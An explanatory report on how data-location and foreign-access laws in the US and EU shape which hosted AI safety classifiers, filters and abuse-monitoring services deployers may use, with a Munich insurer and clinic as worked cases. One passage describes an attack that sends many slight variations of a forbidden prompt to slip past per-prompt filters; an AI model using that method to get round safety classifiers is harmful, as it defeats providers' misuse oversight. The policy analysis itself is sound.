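# How data sovereignty and jurisdiction rules constrain which AI safety tools deployers can use

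## How hosted safety tools work and where their data goes

Data sovereignty and jurisdiction rules are laws and policies about where organisations may keep data and which states can demand it. They matter for AI safety because many of the tools that check AI systems for misuse are hosted, meaning that they run on another company's servers and receive the text they check. These tools include classifiers, moderation services and monitoring systems. A bank with a customer chatbot, for example, usually rents the underlying model from another company and often relies on a hosted safety tool as well. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the company that builds or sells the model is the provider. The text sent to the safety tool may contain account details or, in a hospital or a ministry, diagnoses or state secrets. If the law stops the deployer from sending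 that text, the deployer cannot use the tool.

It is not obvious how often data sovereignty and jurisdiction rules change which safety tools deployers use, or whether oversight gets worse, better or merely different when they do. It could get worse if a deployer replaces a strong hosted tool with a weak one of its own. But a deployer that loses the provider's monitoring may start to monitor its own traffic, and it knows its users better than the provider does.

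Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each with limits. Statutes and regulations set out what deployers may do, which can differ from what they actually do. Providers' documents describe the default monitoring and how customers can reduce it, but customers mostly have to trust these descriptions. Tests that run hosted and self-run classifiers on the same prompts can compare their accuracy, at least on similar prompts. Statistical reasoning can estimate how much misuse goes undetected when nobody can combine records, but the estimates depend on assumptions about how the misuse is spread. Surveys and procurement records show what organisations bought or say they want, but rarely whether the reason was law, price or politics. Case histories from China and from military networks are useful because hosted foreign tools are often completely unavailable there.

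### One request from user to model and back

For example, an insurer in Munich might run a customer chatbot on an OpenAI model that it rents through Microsoft's Azure cloud and has set up in Germany. A customer might ask the chatbot about a claim and mention an illness.

The message arrives first at the insurer's own software. Before sending it on, the insurer can run it through a safety classifier, a program (today often a language model itself) that sorts text into categories such as violence or self-harm. The insurer can do this through a moderation API, an interface that sends text to a hosted classifier and returns a verdict. OpenAI offers one for free. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. The insurer then decides whether to block the message, pass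 it to an employee, or act against an account that keeps sending such messages. OpenAI lists no data retention for these calls. Microsoft likewise promises in *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety* that its stand-alone classifier does not store the input text or send anything outside the region the customer chose.

The insurer could also run the classifier on machines it controls. Self-run classifiers usually have open weights, meaning that the developer has published the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The deployer writes its own content policy and the model judges each message against it. OpenAI does not serve these models through its API, so the deployer has to find hardware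 to run them on. A self-run tool need not have open weights, however. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* advertises the company's classifier for use on a customer's own premises as well as in the cloud.

The message then goes to Azure, where Microsoft runs its own filters on the prompt before the model answers and on the answer before it leaves Azure. The filters work in real time, and their classifier models store no text. Every Azure customer can adjust how strict the filters are, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off, wholly or in part. If the insurer also runs a classifier on both the prompt and the answer, the exchange passes through four checks before the insurer's customer reads the answer.

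The insurer also keeps its own log of the conversation and decides, within the law, what goes into it and how long to keep it. It may build the log itself or use third-party monitoring, a service run by a company that is neither the deployer nor the model provider. If it uses such a service, that company holds another copy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets customers export activity records to a third-party service, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* warns that the service's own retention and access rules then apply. Cloud companies also sell monitoring. Microsoft's Defender for AI, for instance, gives a customer's security team alerts about attacks on an AI application, along with the prompts that triggered them.

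In abuse monitoring, the provider checks its customers' traffic for misuse. This serves the provider more than the deployer, because it aims to find customers who break the terms of service. Microsoft uses algorithms to look for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse, and when they find it, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, an AI model reviews the sample, and Microsoft stores nothing for this review. Microsoft does store samples for human review, in the geography where the customer set up the service. Its privacy documentation doesn't specify how many days it keeps them. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a post on Microsoft's question forum, Simon (2025) pointed out that an earlier version of the documentation had promised storage for up to thirty days and that the sentence was no longer there.

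Finally, a person may review the data. Microsoft's reviewers are employees who can open only records that the system has flagged or that are part of a suspicious pattern. They retrieve these records by request number from secured workstations, after a manager approves access. For services set up in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are also located there.

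The insurer and Microsoft have different information about how the chatbot is used. Microsoft's abuse monitoring works at the level of the insurer's Azure resource, according to Microsoft's introduction to a separate tool that ranks individual users by how abusive they seem. That tool works only if the deployer attaches a user identifier to each request. Without one, Microsoft can't easily tell a customer who is probing the chatbot for weaknesses from the insurer's other customers. The insurer can tell them apart, but it doesn't know about similar probing at other companies.

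### What other providers keep

With another supplier, the early steps would be much the same, but the storage would differ. Google logs prompts to its ordinary models only when a classifier flags them as suspicious. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, resells many developers' models through its Bedrock service, and according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the storage rules vary by model. Anthropic requires data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models.

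| Service | What the provider stores by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Logs of most use, which may include prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI models on Azure (Microsoft) | Samples flagged for human review | No period given |
| Google's ordinary models, standard online terms | Prompts under suspicion | Up to 90 days |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock, except open-weight ones (AWS) | Traffic that a classifier flags | Up to 30 days |
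| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock (AWS) | All traffic | Up to 30 days |
| Covered Models on Anthropic's API | All prompts and responses | 30 days, longer if flagged |

Anthropic's descriptions of how long it keeps data from its other models do not quite match. The developer documentation describes conversation content as "not retained by default", while *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. A deployer with a strict regulator would want to know which is right. In either case, Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and, according to the second document, its classifier scores for up to seven years.

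Whether a provider logs prompts can depend on the customer's contract as well as the model. Google, for example, exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging on its ordinary models.

### Zero data retention

Deployers can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. Getting it usually takes more than changing a setting. OpenAI approves customers individually and holds them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Google's cloud customers have to take separate steps for each kind of stored data, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

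The exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) can be large. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. So "zero" describes ordinary requests and is least accurate for those that look dangerous, which may also be the most sensitive.

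Real-time filters keep running under ZDR. Anthropic's *Covered Models* confirms that the company's classifiers still check all traffic from customers granted ZDR. But ZDR removes the record of that traffic, which rules out much cross-session detection (finding misuse by analysing many requests, sessions or accounts together). One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that checks each prompt separately cannot detect that they are part of a series.

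Azure has a related option, modified abuse monitoring, under which Microsoft neither stores samples nor has people review them. Customers can confirm in the Azure portal that the storage is off. Automated checks may continue, and if they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but does not say by how much. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, which probably excludes many small deployers.

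### Where data sits, who can read it and who must hand it over

Discussions of these arrangements often confuse data residency with data localisation. Data residency is a provider's commitment to store data, and sometimes to process it, in a region the customer chooses. This commitment can be narrow. OpenAI's excludes account, billing and usage data, and in most of its regions it covers storage but not running the model. A data localisation law requires data to be kept in a country or limits sending it abroad. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* gives the example of the European Health Data Space, under which certain bodies must store and process electronic health data inside the EU for some operations.

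Data sovereignty is the broader aim of ensuring that only a chosen state's law, and people answerable to it, can reach or control the data. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (Fekete and Salloum, 2025) states the aim for Canada as exclusive authority for Canadian courts over data inside the country. Using a data centre in the right country does not achieve this by itself, because the place of storage does not always determine whose laws apply, as the law firm Hill Dickinson notes in *Do you know where your data is?* (2026).

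Where data sits, who can read it, and who can be ordered to produce it are separate questions. Suppose Microsoft's system flags the Munich customer's message and stores it in Germany for human review. At Microsoft, only a small group of employees in the European Economic Area can read it. But Microsoft is an American company, and Global Relay's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK data sovereignty* explains that a US law, the CLOUD Act, covers data in a provider's possession, custody or control even when the data is overseas. An American authority may therefore be able to order Microsoft to hand over the message, even though a German wrote it to a German insurer and it never left Germany.

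Each answer can change without changing the others. If the insurer picks Azure's "Global" option, Microsoft may process the message in any country where it runs the model, although anything it stores remains in Germany. Encryption affects who can read the data. OpenAI has been developing storage on its own servers that only the customer's keys can unlock, so that OpenAI's staff cannot read the content. But customer-held keys do not always cover safety records. Google does not apply them to the prompt logs it keeps for abuse monitoring, so a deployer may hold the keys to all its data except the messages that looked suspicious.

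Who holds the records depends on where a deployer buys the model. When a customer uses Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, AWS stores and reviews the traffic and does not share it with Anthropic. The arrangement on Google's cloud is less clear, because Google requires customers of the same model to let it share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's environment.

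The Munich insurer could reduce its exposure by applying for modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft would then store no samples for its employees to review or an authority to demand. Replacing a hosted moderation API with a self-run classifier would keep the text in-house for that check, but the message would still go to Azure because the model has to receive it to answer it. A rule strict enough to forbid the hosted classifier will therefore often forbid the hosted model as well. If the insurer moves both onto its own machines, it loses the provider's model, filters and abuse monitoring, and must arrange any human review itself.

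## What American access laws and European transfer rules require

An American order for the Munich customer's message would have to meet the conditions of American law, and Microsoft could comply without penalty in Europe only if European law also allowed it. The main question under American law is whether a company controls the data, while under European law it is where the data goes, who receives it and on what legal ground.

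### The CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act came out of a dispute over a Microsoft customer's data in Ireland. American investigators in a drugs case had a warrant for the data, but Microsoft refused to hand it over. In July 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft, holding that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on when service providers must disclose customers' data, did not cover data on servers abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018.

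The core of the US Congress' *CLOUD Act* (2018) is one sentence added to the older law. It requires providers to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records within their "possession, custody, or control", whether these are inside or outside the United States. It applies to electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), the government's official account of the Act, gives email providers, phone companies, social media platforms and cloud storage as examples. A company that sells access to a hosted classifier is selling processing over a network, so it is probably covered too. Many deployers are not covered, because having a website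 does not by itself bring a company under the Act.

The provider must also be within the reach of American courts, but it need not be American. The Department of Justice says a foreign company's exposure depends on how far it has deliberately directed its business at the United States. The law firm CMS is blunter, saying that a European company that sells to customers in the United States "would still be caught". CMS also treats any European entity with an American parent as covered, while the department says that whether a parent has enough control over its subsidiary's data depends on the facts. A court would probably find control if a large cloud company ran its European data centres as part of one global system. The answer is less clear for a European subsidiary whose parent has no technical access to the data.

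To obtain the content of messages, the department says, an investigator must swear to facts that show probable cause to believe that a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. An independent judge must then approve a warrant that describes what the investigator may take. According to CMS's summary, however, the statute requires a warrant only for messages that a communications provider has stored for up to 180 days. It allows a subpoena or a court order for older messages and for data held by a remote computing service. A court order requires only specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the content is relevant and material to a criminal investigation. A hosted classifier looks more like a remote computing service than an email provider, so on paper its logs may have the weaker protection. The difference is smaller in practice, because a federal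 appeals court ruled in 2010 that the US Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and federal investigators have generally sought warrants for content since then.

Justice Department policy advises prosecutors to ask a business for its own data before asking its cloud provider, if this is practical and would not harm the investigation. The policy also requires prosecutors who want data from abroad to get approval from the department's Office of International Affairs. A provider may tell its customer about an order unless a judge forbids it. The CLOUD Act creates no duty to decrypt, so customer-held keys can protect stored text, but a classifier needs unencrypted text to work.

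A provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a disclosure order if it reasonably believes that the customer is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court then weighs, among other things, the interests of both governments, the penalties the provider faces, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way.

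A provider that faces a conflict with German law cannot use this route. A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States in force under the Act and gives providers similar rights to object. The US Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia. For the European Union, it lists only a 2019 joint statement on negotiations and a 2023 announcement that they would resume. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) reports that events in 2026 froze the talks. A provider can still rely on comity, the older doctrine under which American courts take account of foreign law, because the Act expressly preserves it. But CMS knew of no cloud provider that had needed to test the doctrine in court, so it is hard to predict how an American judge would weigh a German patient's privacy against an American investigation.

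A CLOUD Act agreement would also help European investigators. As Swire and Daskal explain, the Stored Communications Act generally prohibits American providers from giving the content of communications to foreign governments, even when a foreign court has ordered disclosure in a domestic case about a local suspect. German police who want a suspect's chatbot logs from an American provider may therefore have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to obtain the evidence. This can take many months. An agreement would remove this prohibition for qualifying orders, and the EU could also ask for limits on American orders that target its residents.

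### Section 702

The CLOUD Act deals with criminal investigations. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act dealt with intelligence and did not require a court order for each target. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted general procedures to a special court, which could approve them for up to a year. The government could then direct communications providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) put the number of targets at nearly 350,000.

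A deployer in Munich would have had good reason to worry more about this than about the CLOUD Act. Collection could continue into the future, its purpose was foreign intelligence, and no judge had to find probable cause against the person concerned. Directives were also secret, so a deployer would probably never learn of one. But the government had to select targets for their intelligence value. Most customer chatbots hold little information of that kind, so an insurer has less to worry about than a ministry or an arms manufacturer.

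Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Collection under it continues because existing orders and directives remain valid until they expire. Lawmakers and congressional aides have said that the court approved the programme for a year in March 2026, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the date collection must end. Until then, providers must comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

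After that date the government will generally need an individual order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. But Congress may renew the law before then. The House voted 235 to 191 in April 2026 for a three-year extension, and in November senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits. The reform that opponents want most, a warrant requirement, would do little for Europeans because it covers searches for Americans' communications in the collected data. One Senate bill would also narrow the definition of the providers the government can direct, which could matter more to hosted tools. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

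### European rules on transfers and foreign orders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits personal data to leave the European Economic Area only under the conditions in Articles 44 to 49. The simplest is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, Article 46 allows transfers under safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission has approved. Article 49 adds exceptions, such as when a person has explicitly consented or when someone's life is at stake, but a company can't normally base a routine service on them.

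Section 702 became important to European companies through *Schrems II*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court struck down Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision for participating American companies. It found that American surveillance under section 702 and a separate presidential order went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. Standard contractual clauses survived, but an exporter using them must check whether the destination country's law undermines the clauses. If it does, the exporter must add protection, such as encryption, or stop the transfer.

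Three years later the Commission adopted a replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It relies largely on a 2022 executive order that limits American intelligence collection to what is necessary and proportionate and lets Europeans complain to a new Data Protection Review Court. American companies join by certifying that they follow the framework's principles, and European organisations can then send them personal data without further safeguards.

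Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework. The court dismissed the case in September 2025, accepting that the review court was independent enough and that American law limited bulk collection enough. However, it judged the framework on the facts of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it, so it did not consider the removal in January 2025 of the Democratic members of the American privacy oversight board, which has a role in the framework. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. In 2026 Tech Policy Press reported that the Commission still stood by the framework, that European officials were worried about the strength of Washington's commitments, and that Europe's courts would probably decide whether the framework survived. The lapse of section 702 could help the framework's defenders, if it lasts. But the framework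 relies on an executive order, which is weaker than a statute because a president can revoke it.

Under Article 48, a foreign court's judgment or an authority's decision that requires disclosure of personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article leaves the other grounds for transfer open. In a 2019 joint assessment of the CLOUD Act, the EU's data protection authorities concluded that an American warrant alone gives a provider no lawful ground to hand over personal data. They saw room for exceptions only in rare cases, mainly to protect the life or safety of the person the data describes.

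The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds rules for non-personal data, which for a safety tool might include a deployer's content policy, system instructions or statistics on blocked messages. Under Article 32, cloud providers must take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing such data in the EU when access would conflict with European or national law. If no international agreement covers an order, the provider may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate, and allows a court to review objections and consider the European interests at stake. An American warrant might well pass this test. The provider must then disclose as little as it can and generally tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

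Article 28 of the Data Act is more useful to someone choosing a tool, because it requires providers to publish the jurisdiction that governs the infrastructure behind each service and a general description of their measures against foreign government access. Deployers can read this before signing a contract, but they also have to find out who owns the provider and where its staff work.

### A Munich clinic and a moderation service in Frankfurt

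Suppose a clinic in Munich runs a chatbot for patients and sends each message to a moderation service that an American company hosts in Frankfurt. One patient writes that she has stopped taking her antidepressants and has thought about harming herself. The clinic wants the service to flag this message so that a nurse can call her.

Her message is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. The clinic needs a legal ground to process it, such as the provision of care, and a contract that binds the moderation service to its instructions. It will almost certainly need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients. German criminal law also requires the clinic to bind outside contractors to medical secrecy. If the clinic treats patients with statutory health insurance, the German social code allows a cloud service to process their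 health data only in the EU, in certain associated countries or in a country with an adequacy decision, and requires the service to have a recognised security attestation.

The clinic then needs to find out who receives the message. It might sign its contract with the American company's German subsidiary, which processes everything in Frankfurt and gives nobody outside the EU access. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered an almost identical arrangement in its guidelines on transfers. It concluded that the customer makes no transfer to a third country, even if the subsidiary's parent is subject to foreign access laws. So the clinic does not need the Data Privacy Framework or standard clauses to send the message to Frankfurt.

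The answer changes if an employee in the United States can open flagged messages, because remote access from outside the EU counts as a transfer. The clinic can rely on the Data Privacy Framework if the American recipient has certified. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, most companies would fall back on standard clauses and a case-by-case assessment. A clinic under the social code's localisation rule could not use that fallback for processing in the United States, because the rule requires an adequacy decision. It would have to insist on reviewers in Europe or find another tool.

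Even without a transfer, the clinic has to assess the risk of an American order. The GDPR allows it to use only contractors that offer sufficient guarantees, and under the Board's guidelines, that judgement includes foreign access laws. The clinic would look at how long the service keeps messages, who can read them and whether the company promises to challenge orders. The clinic might also remove names before sending anything, although a patient's own words can identify her.

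Now suppose an American prosecutor obtains a warrant for the patient's messages. European law forbids the provider to hand them over solely because the warrant demands them. If the provider complies, it goes beyond the clinic's instructions, becomes responsible in its own right for the disclosure and risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If it refuses, it may be in contempt of an American court. It could ask the prosecutor to approach the clinic or use mutual legal assistance, and it could object in court on grounds of comity. The provider faces this conflict more directly than the clinic does, but the patient bears the consequences if the provider obeys the warrant.

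Other arrangements would change the clinic's position as follows.

| Moderation service | Transfer outside the EU? | What an American order could reach |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, Frankfurt, no access from outside the EU | No | Stored messages, if a company within American jurisdiction controls them |
| American-owned, Frankfurt, reviewers in the United States | Yes | Stored messages |
| American-owned, Frankfurt, keeps nothing | No, if nobody outside the EU has access | No past messages; surveillance orders might cover future ones |
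| EU-owned, with business in the United States | No, if nobody outside the EU has access | Depends on its American contacts and who controls the data |
| EU-owned, no American business or suppliers | No | Probably nothing directly; American authorities could ask Germany for help |

A tool that keeps nothing still processes personal data, so the clinic still needs the contract and the legal ground. But keeping nothing greatly reduces exposure to the CLOUD Act, because a provider can't disclose a message it no longer has. The clinic should check whether the provider makes an exception for flagged messages, since this patient's message is the kind that a classifier flags.

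European ownership also helps, but courts outside Europe may still be able to order disclosure of the data. In 2024 a Canadian court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to produce subscriber and account data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that the subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law. According to CMS, a judge ruled against the company in September 2025, and it has applied for judicial review. A European provider with an American subsidiary could face a similar demand. An EU-owned moderation service that rents its servers from an American cloud company could too, since the order could go to the cloud company.

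### Are American-owned services illegal in Europe?

The GDPR does not prohibit hiring a contractor because of its nationality or its parent company's, so the common claim that the CLOUD Act makes American-owned services incompatible with the GDPR goes too far. Article 48 restricts what a provider may do when it receives a foreign order, but it does not ban hiring the provider.

A German court has ruled on a case similar to the clinic's. Two municipal hospital companies wanted software to manage patients' discharge, and the winning bidder planned to use a Luxembourg subsidiary of an American cloud group, with servers in Germany. In July 2022, a procurement tribunal in Baden-Württemberg excluded the bid, reasoning that the mere possibility of American access amounted to an unlawful transfer. The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe reversed the decision two months later. It held that the hospitals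 could rely on the bidder's promise to process the data only in Germany, and did not have to assume that the subsidiary would follow unlawful instructions from its parent.

A deployer breaks the law if it sends personal data to an uncertified American company without any safeguards, or if it knowingly uses a contractor that will ignore European law. Sector rules and public tenders can also exclude American-owned providers where the GDPR would not. In most other cases, the deployer has to assess the risk and document its assessment. A large bank can afford this legal work more easily than a small clinic, and a cautious lawyer may advise against a hosted tool that a court would have allowed.

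### The American defence and the European reply

The US Department of Justice maintains that the CLOUD Act only clarified powers investigators already had. It points out that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to be able to compel companies in their territory to produce data the companies control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The department lists Belgium, France, Ireland and Spain among the countries that claim this power. The EU's own e-evidence rules, which apply from August 2026, have since strengthened the argument. They let an authority in one member state order data directly from a provider in another, and require foreign companies that offer services in the EU to have an establishment or representative there to receive such orders.

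The word "clarified" is harder to defend. The department notes that many American courts disagreed with the 2016 ruling for Microsoft, but that ruling was the law in one part of the country until Congress acted. A European company that kept its email on Microsoft's servers in Dublin had a protection in 2017 that it had lost by 2019.

In a cable of 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by 19 December. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend it* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, says they were to stress that the American system has safeguards such as judicial review, that many other countries have similar rules, and that China's data laws are different because they offer no due process or right of appeal. Rubio also complained that France's SecNumCloud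 certification and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act shut American companies out of contracts, and noted that the debate had spread to Malaysia. The cable was at least his fourth in a year defending American technology companies.

The comparison with other democracies is fair for criminal investigations, but it doesn't address the European objection to section 702, under which no judge approved individual targets. An American court, applying American law, would also still decide whether German privacy interests outweigh an American investigation. Good procedure in a foreign court is not enough for someone who wants data sovereignty, because they want the decision made in their own country.

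Europeans often cite Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate as evidence of the reach of American access laws. In June 2025 a committee of inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' consent. He said that he could not, but added that it had never happened and that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded. Politicians and European cloud companies widely quoted his statement that he could not give the guarantee. It accurately described a legal duty that had been public since 2018, and any other company subject to American jurisdiction would have had to say the same.

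The available figures support the second half of his answer. According to CMS, Microsoft received 173 requests for enterprise cloud customers' data from law enforcement agencies worldwide in the second half of 2024. It gave American law enforcement content that five non-American enterprise customers had stored outside the United States. None of the five was based in the EU or a European Free Trade Association country. Amazon reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has not disclosed to the American government any content that AWS enterprise or government customers stored outside the United States.

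The companies report these numbers themselves, and Microsoft's cover only law enforcement requests. American law lets companies publish the number of national security demands only in broad ranges, so outsiders can't tell how many concern European businesses. The figures also describe ordinary cloud content such as email and documents, and don't count AI prompts or safety logs separately. Safety logs could attract more requests than most business data because they may hold flagged messages that are evidence of possible crimes. For the Munich clinic, though, the record so far suggests that an American criminal order for a patient's message is very unlikely.

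## Europe's sovereign-cloud rules and its oversight duties

A government can bar deployers from using American-owned services even though the risk of an American order is low. France already does this for its most sensitive public data, and in June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would do something similar across the EU. These rules mainly affect public bodies. The EU's AI Act will require many deployers to monitor their AI systems, keep logs and report serious incidents. A public hospital could therefore lose access to a hosted safety tool at about the time it becomes legally required to monitor its AI systems.

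### Rules already in use

SecNumCloud is a security qualification that ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, awards to cloud services. Version 3.2, from 2022, added protection against foreign law. A provider must have its headquarters and main establishment in the EU and must store and process customer data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of its capital or voting rights individually and 39% together. The provider may use a foreign company's technology, but that company must have no practical means of obtaining customers' data.

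The ownership caps exclude the European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but not their software. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology in France, and ANSSI qualified its service in December 2025. Providers choose whether to apply for SecNumCloud, but their customers press them to do so. A 2024 French law requires state administrations and some public agencies to protect especially sensitive data from non-EU authorities when they use a commercial cloud, and SecNumCloud is the usual way to show that they do. The law does not bind most private companies.

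The Commission wrote its October 2025 Cloud Sovereignty Framework to score bids in a single tender, worth up to €180 million over six years, to supply cloud services to EU institutions. It rates each bid from 0 to 4 on eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain, and control over data and AI. A bid must reach a minimum rating on every objective, and a weighted score then counts towards the award. The framework isn't binding outside the tender, though other buyers can copy it. Unlike SecNumCloud, it covers where AI models come from, so a service built on an American classifier could lose points even if a European company runs it.

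### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU-wide scale in its *Cloud and AI Development Act*, COM(2026) 502. The proposal combines a plan to build more data centres with rules on which cloud services public bodies may buy. The Commission argues that Europe depends too heavily on foreign providers. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share held by EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

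European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing last updated on 18 November, lists the bill as legislation in progress. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve it before it becomes law. It would apply one year after entering into force, so it is unlikely to affect purchases before 2028.

The bill's rules would cover AI tools that run on someone else's servers. The bill uses the EU's existing definition of a cloud computing service, which, according to a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation), includes on-demand access to AI systems "hosted and operated remotely". Hosted classifiers and hosted chatbot models are therefore cloud services. But under the same recital, only the delivery of the AI system is part of the service, not the system itself or its underlying model. The rules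 therefore focus more on who runs a classifier, and where, than on who trained it.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out four "Union assurance levels", each stricter than the one below:

- **Level 1:** The provider has an establishment in the EU and keeps its infrastructure and customer data there, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise. Foreign ownership is allowed. The provider assesses itself.
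- **Level 2:** Staff and technical support must also be in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented foreign governments and companies, including its own parent, from accessing customer data or disrupting the service. From this level up, an independent auditor checks the provider every year.
- **Level 3:** Foreign-controlled providers can't qualify, unless the Commission has recognised their home country as an "associated" one. Staff must be EU citizens.
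- **Level 4:** The exception for associated countries disappears. No foreign company may have effective control over how the software develops.

Customer data here includes both what the customer enters and the logs and telemetry (automatic records of how a service runs) that using the service generates. Stored prompts, classifier scores and abuse-monitoring records would probably all count. From level 2, data generated by using the service may not leave the EU "in any case", and nobody may use it to train a foreign-operated AI system.

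Member states and EU institutions would decide which public activities need more than level 1. They would have to carry out risk assessments within a year of the law's entry into force and at least every two years after that. Each assessment would identify activities that help preserve public order, in areas such as health, energy, policing and defence, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. The assessors would have to consider how sensitive the data is and the risks of unlawful foreign access and disruption. The bill does not list the quality of safety monitoring among these factors, though a government could still consider it. The Commission could overrule a level it considered inappropriate. A public body that had to change services would have at most 12 months to do so.

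Public bodies whose activities fall outside these assessments would have to use level 1 services. In exceptional cases, any public body could buy a service that lacks the required level if no adequate recognised alternative exists, if a similar tender in the previous year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could matter for safety tools, since there may be no recognised supplier of a good classifier for a smaller language or an unusual kind of misuse.

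Private companies would not have to follow the levels. Those in critical sectors such as banking and health could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could make these compulsory later if it could justify that. The Munich insurer could keep its American tools, but a municipal hospital in the same city would have to follow Germany's assessment. The Commission expects regulated companies to imitate public buyers over time.

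### Three safety tools at the four levels

Suppose the municipal hospital wants to screen patients' messages to a chatbot. It could use a classifier that an American company runs in its own data centre in Frankfurt, or the same software run under licence by a European-owned operator. It could also run an open-weight classifier on its own machines.

| Level | American company in Frankfurt | Same software, EU-owned operator | Self-run classifier |
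|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes if it contracts through an EU subsidiary and keeps all data in the EU | Passes | No level required |
| 2 | Uncertain: must prove that it has prevented foreign access | Passes if auditors can examine the software | No level required |
| 3 | Fails unless the Commission recognises the United States | Can pass if the American developer takes no part in support | No level required |
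| 4 | Fails | Probably fails, because the developer controls the software | No level required |

Level 2 is difficult for the American company because customer-held keys cannot hide a message from the classifier that checks it. The company could promise to keep no messages and run the service through a separate subsidiary with its own European staff. An auditor would then have to decide whether this prevents access by a parent company that must obey American orders. In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso of that think tank and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam expect level 2 to leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving large American companies.

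National rules could exclude American-owned providers at level 2 as well in some countries. Level 2 services need a European cybersecurity certificate, but the EU has not yet adopted the scheme for cloud services. Until it does, national schemes apply where they exist. If France treated SecNumCloud as its national scheme, the ownership caps could exclude these providers there.

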